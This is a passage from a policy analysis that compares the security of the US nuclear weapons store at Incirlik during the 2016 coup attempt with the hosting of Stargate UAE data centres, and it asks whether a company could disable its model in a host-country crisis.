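| The host's interests match the owner's | Brookings | Mostly met by the government, but not by the base commander | Mostly met, with doubts about China |
| The host can keep the site secure | Brookings | Not met on the night of the coup attempt | In doubt since the Iranian strikes |
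| The host's law does not give it unwanted access | Brookings | Apparently met, though the agreements are secret | Unclear |
| Physical defences suit the threat | Brookings | Met against intruders, untested against an army | Still being planned |
| Strict security and reporting rules apply | CSIS | Met, with American guards to enforce them | Relaxed for G42 until April 2027 |

The garrison did best on the conditions it could meet by itself, with its own guards, fence and vaults. It did worst where it relied on Turkey to keep order, because for one night the Turkish government could not control its own officers. Someone assessing Turkey in June 2016 would probably have concluded that it could keep order, since it was a NATO member with a large army and had hosted the bombs for 57 years.

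Stargate UAE does worse on nearly every condition that Incirlik met. It has no American garrison, and the July rule loosened the requirements that might have partly replaced one. Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign government's or company's data under its home country's law wherever the machines were. Such an agreement might settle a dispute with a host that respects it, but it would not have helped against General Van, who was ignoring his own government's orders.

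Brookings warns that host governments could gain leverage because moving a data centre costs so much. Incirlik suggests another related but more urgent condition, which is whether the owner could remove or disable its most valuable property in the first hours of a crisis without the host's help. The Americans at Incirlik could not have flown the bombs out that night. A company could erase its model in Abu Dhabi, but only if its staff could still reach the machines, in person or over the network, when it learned of the trouble.
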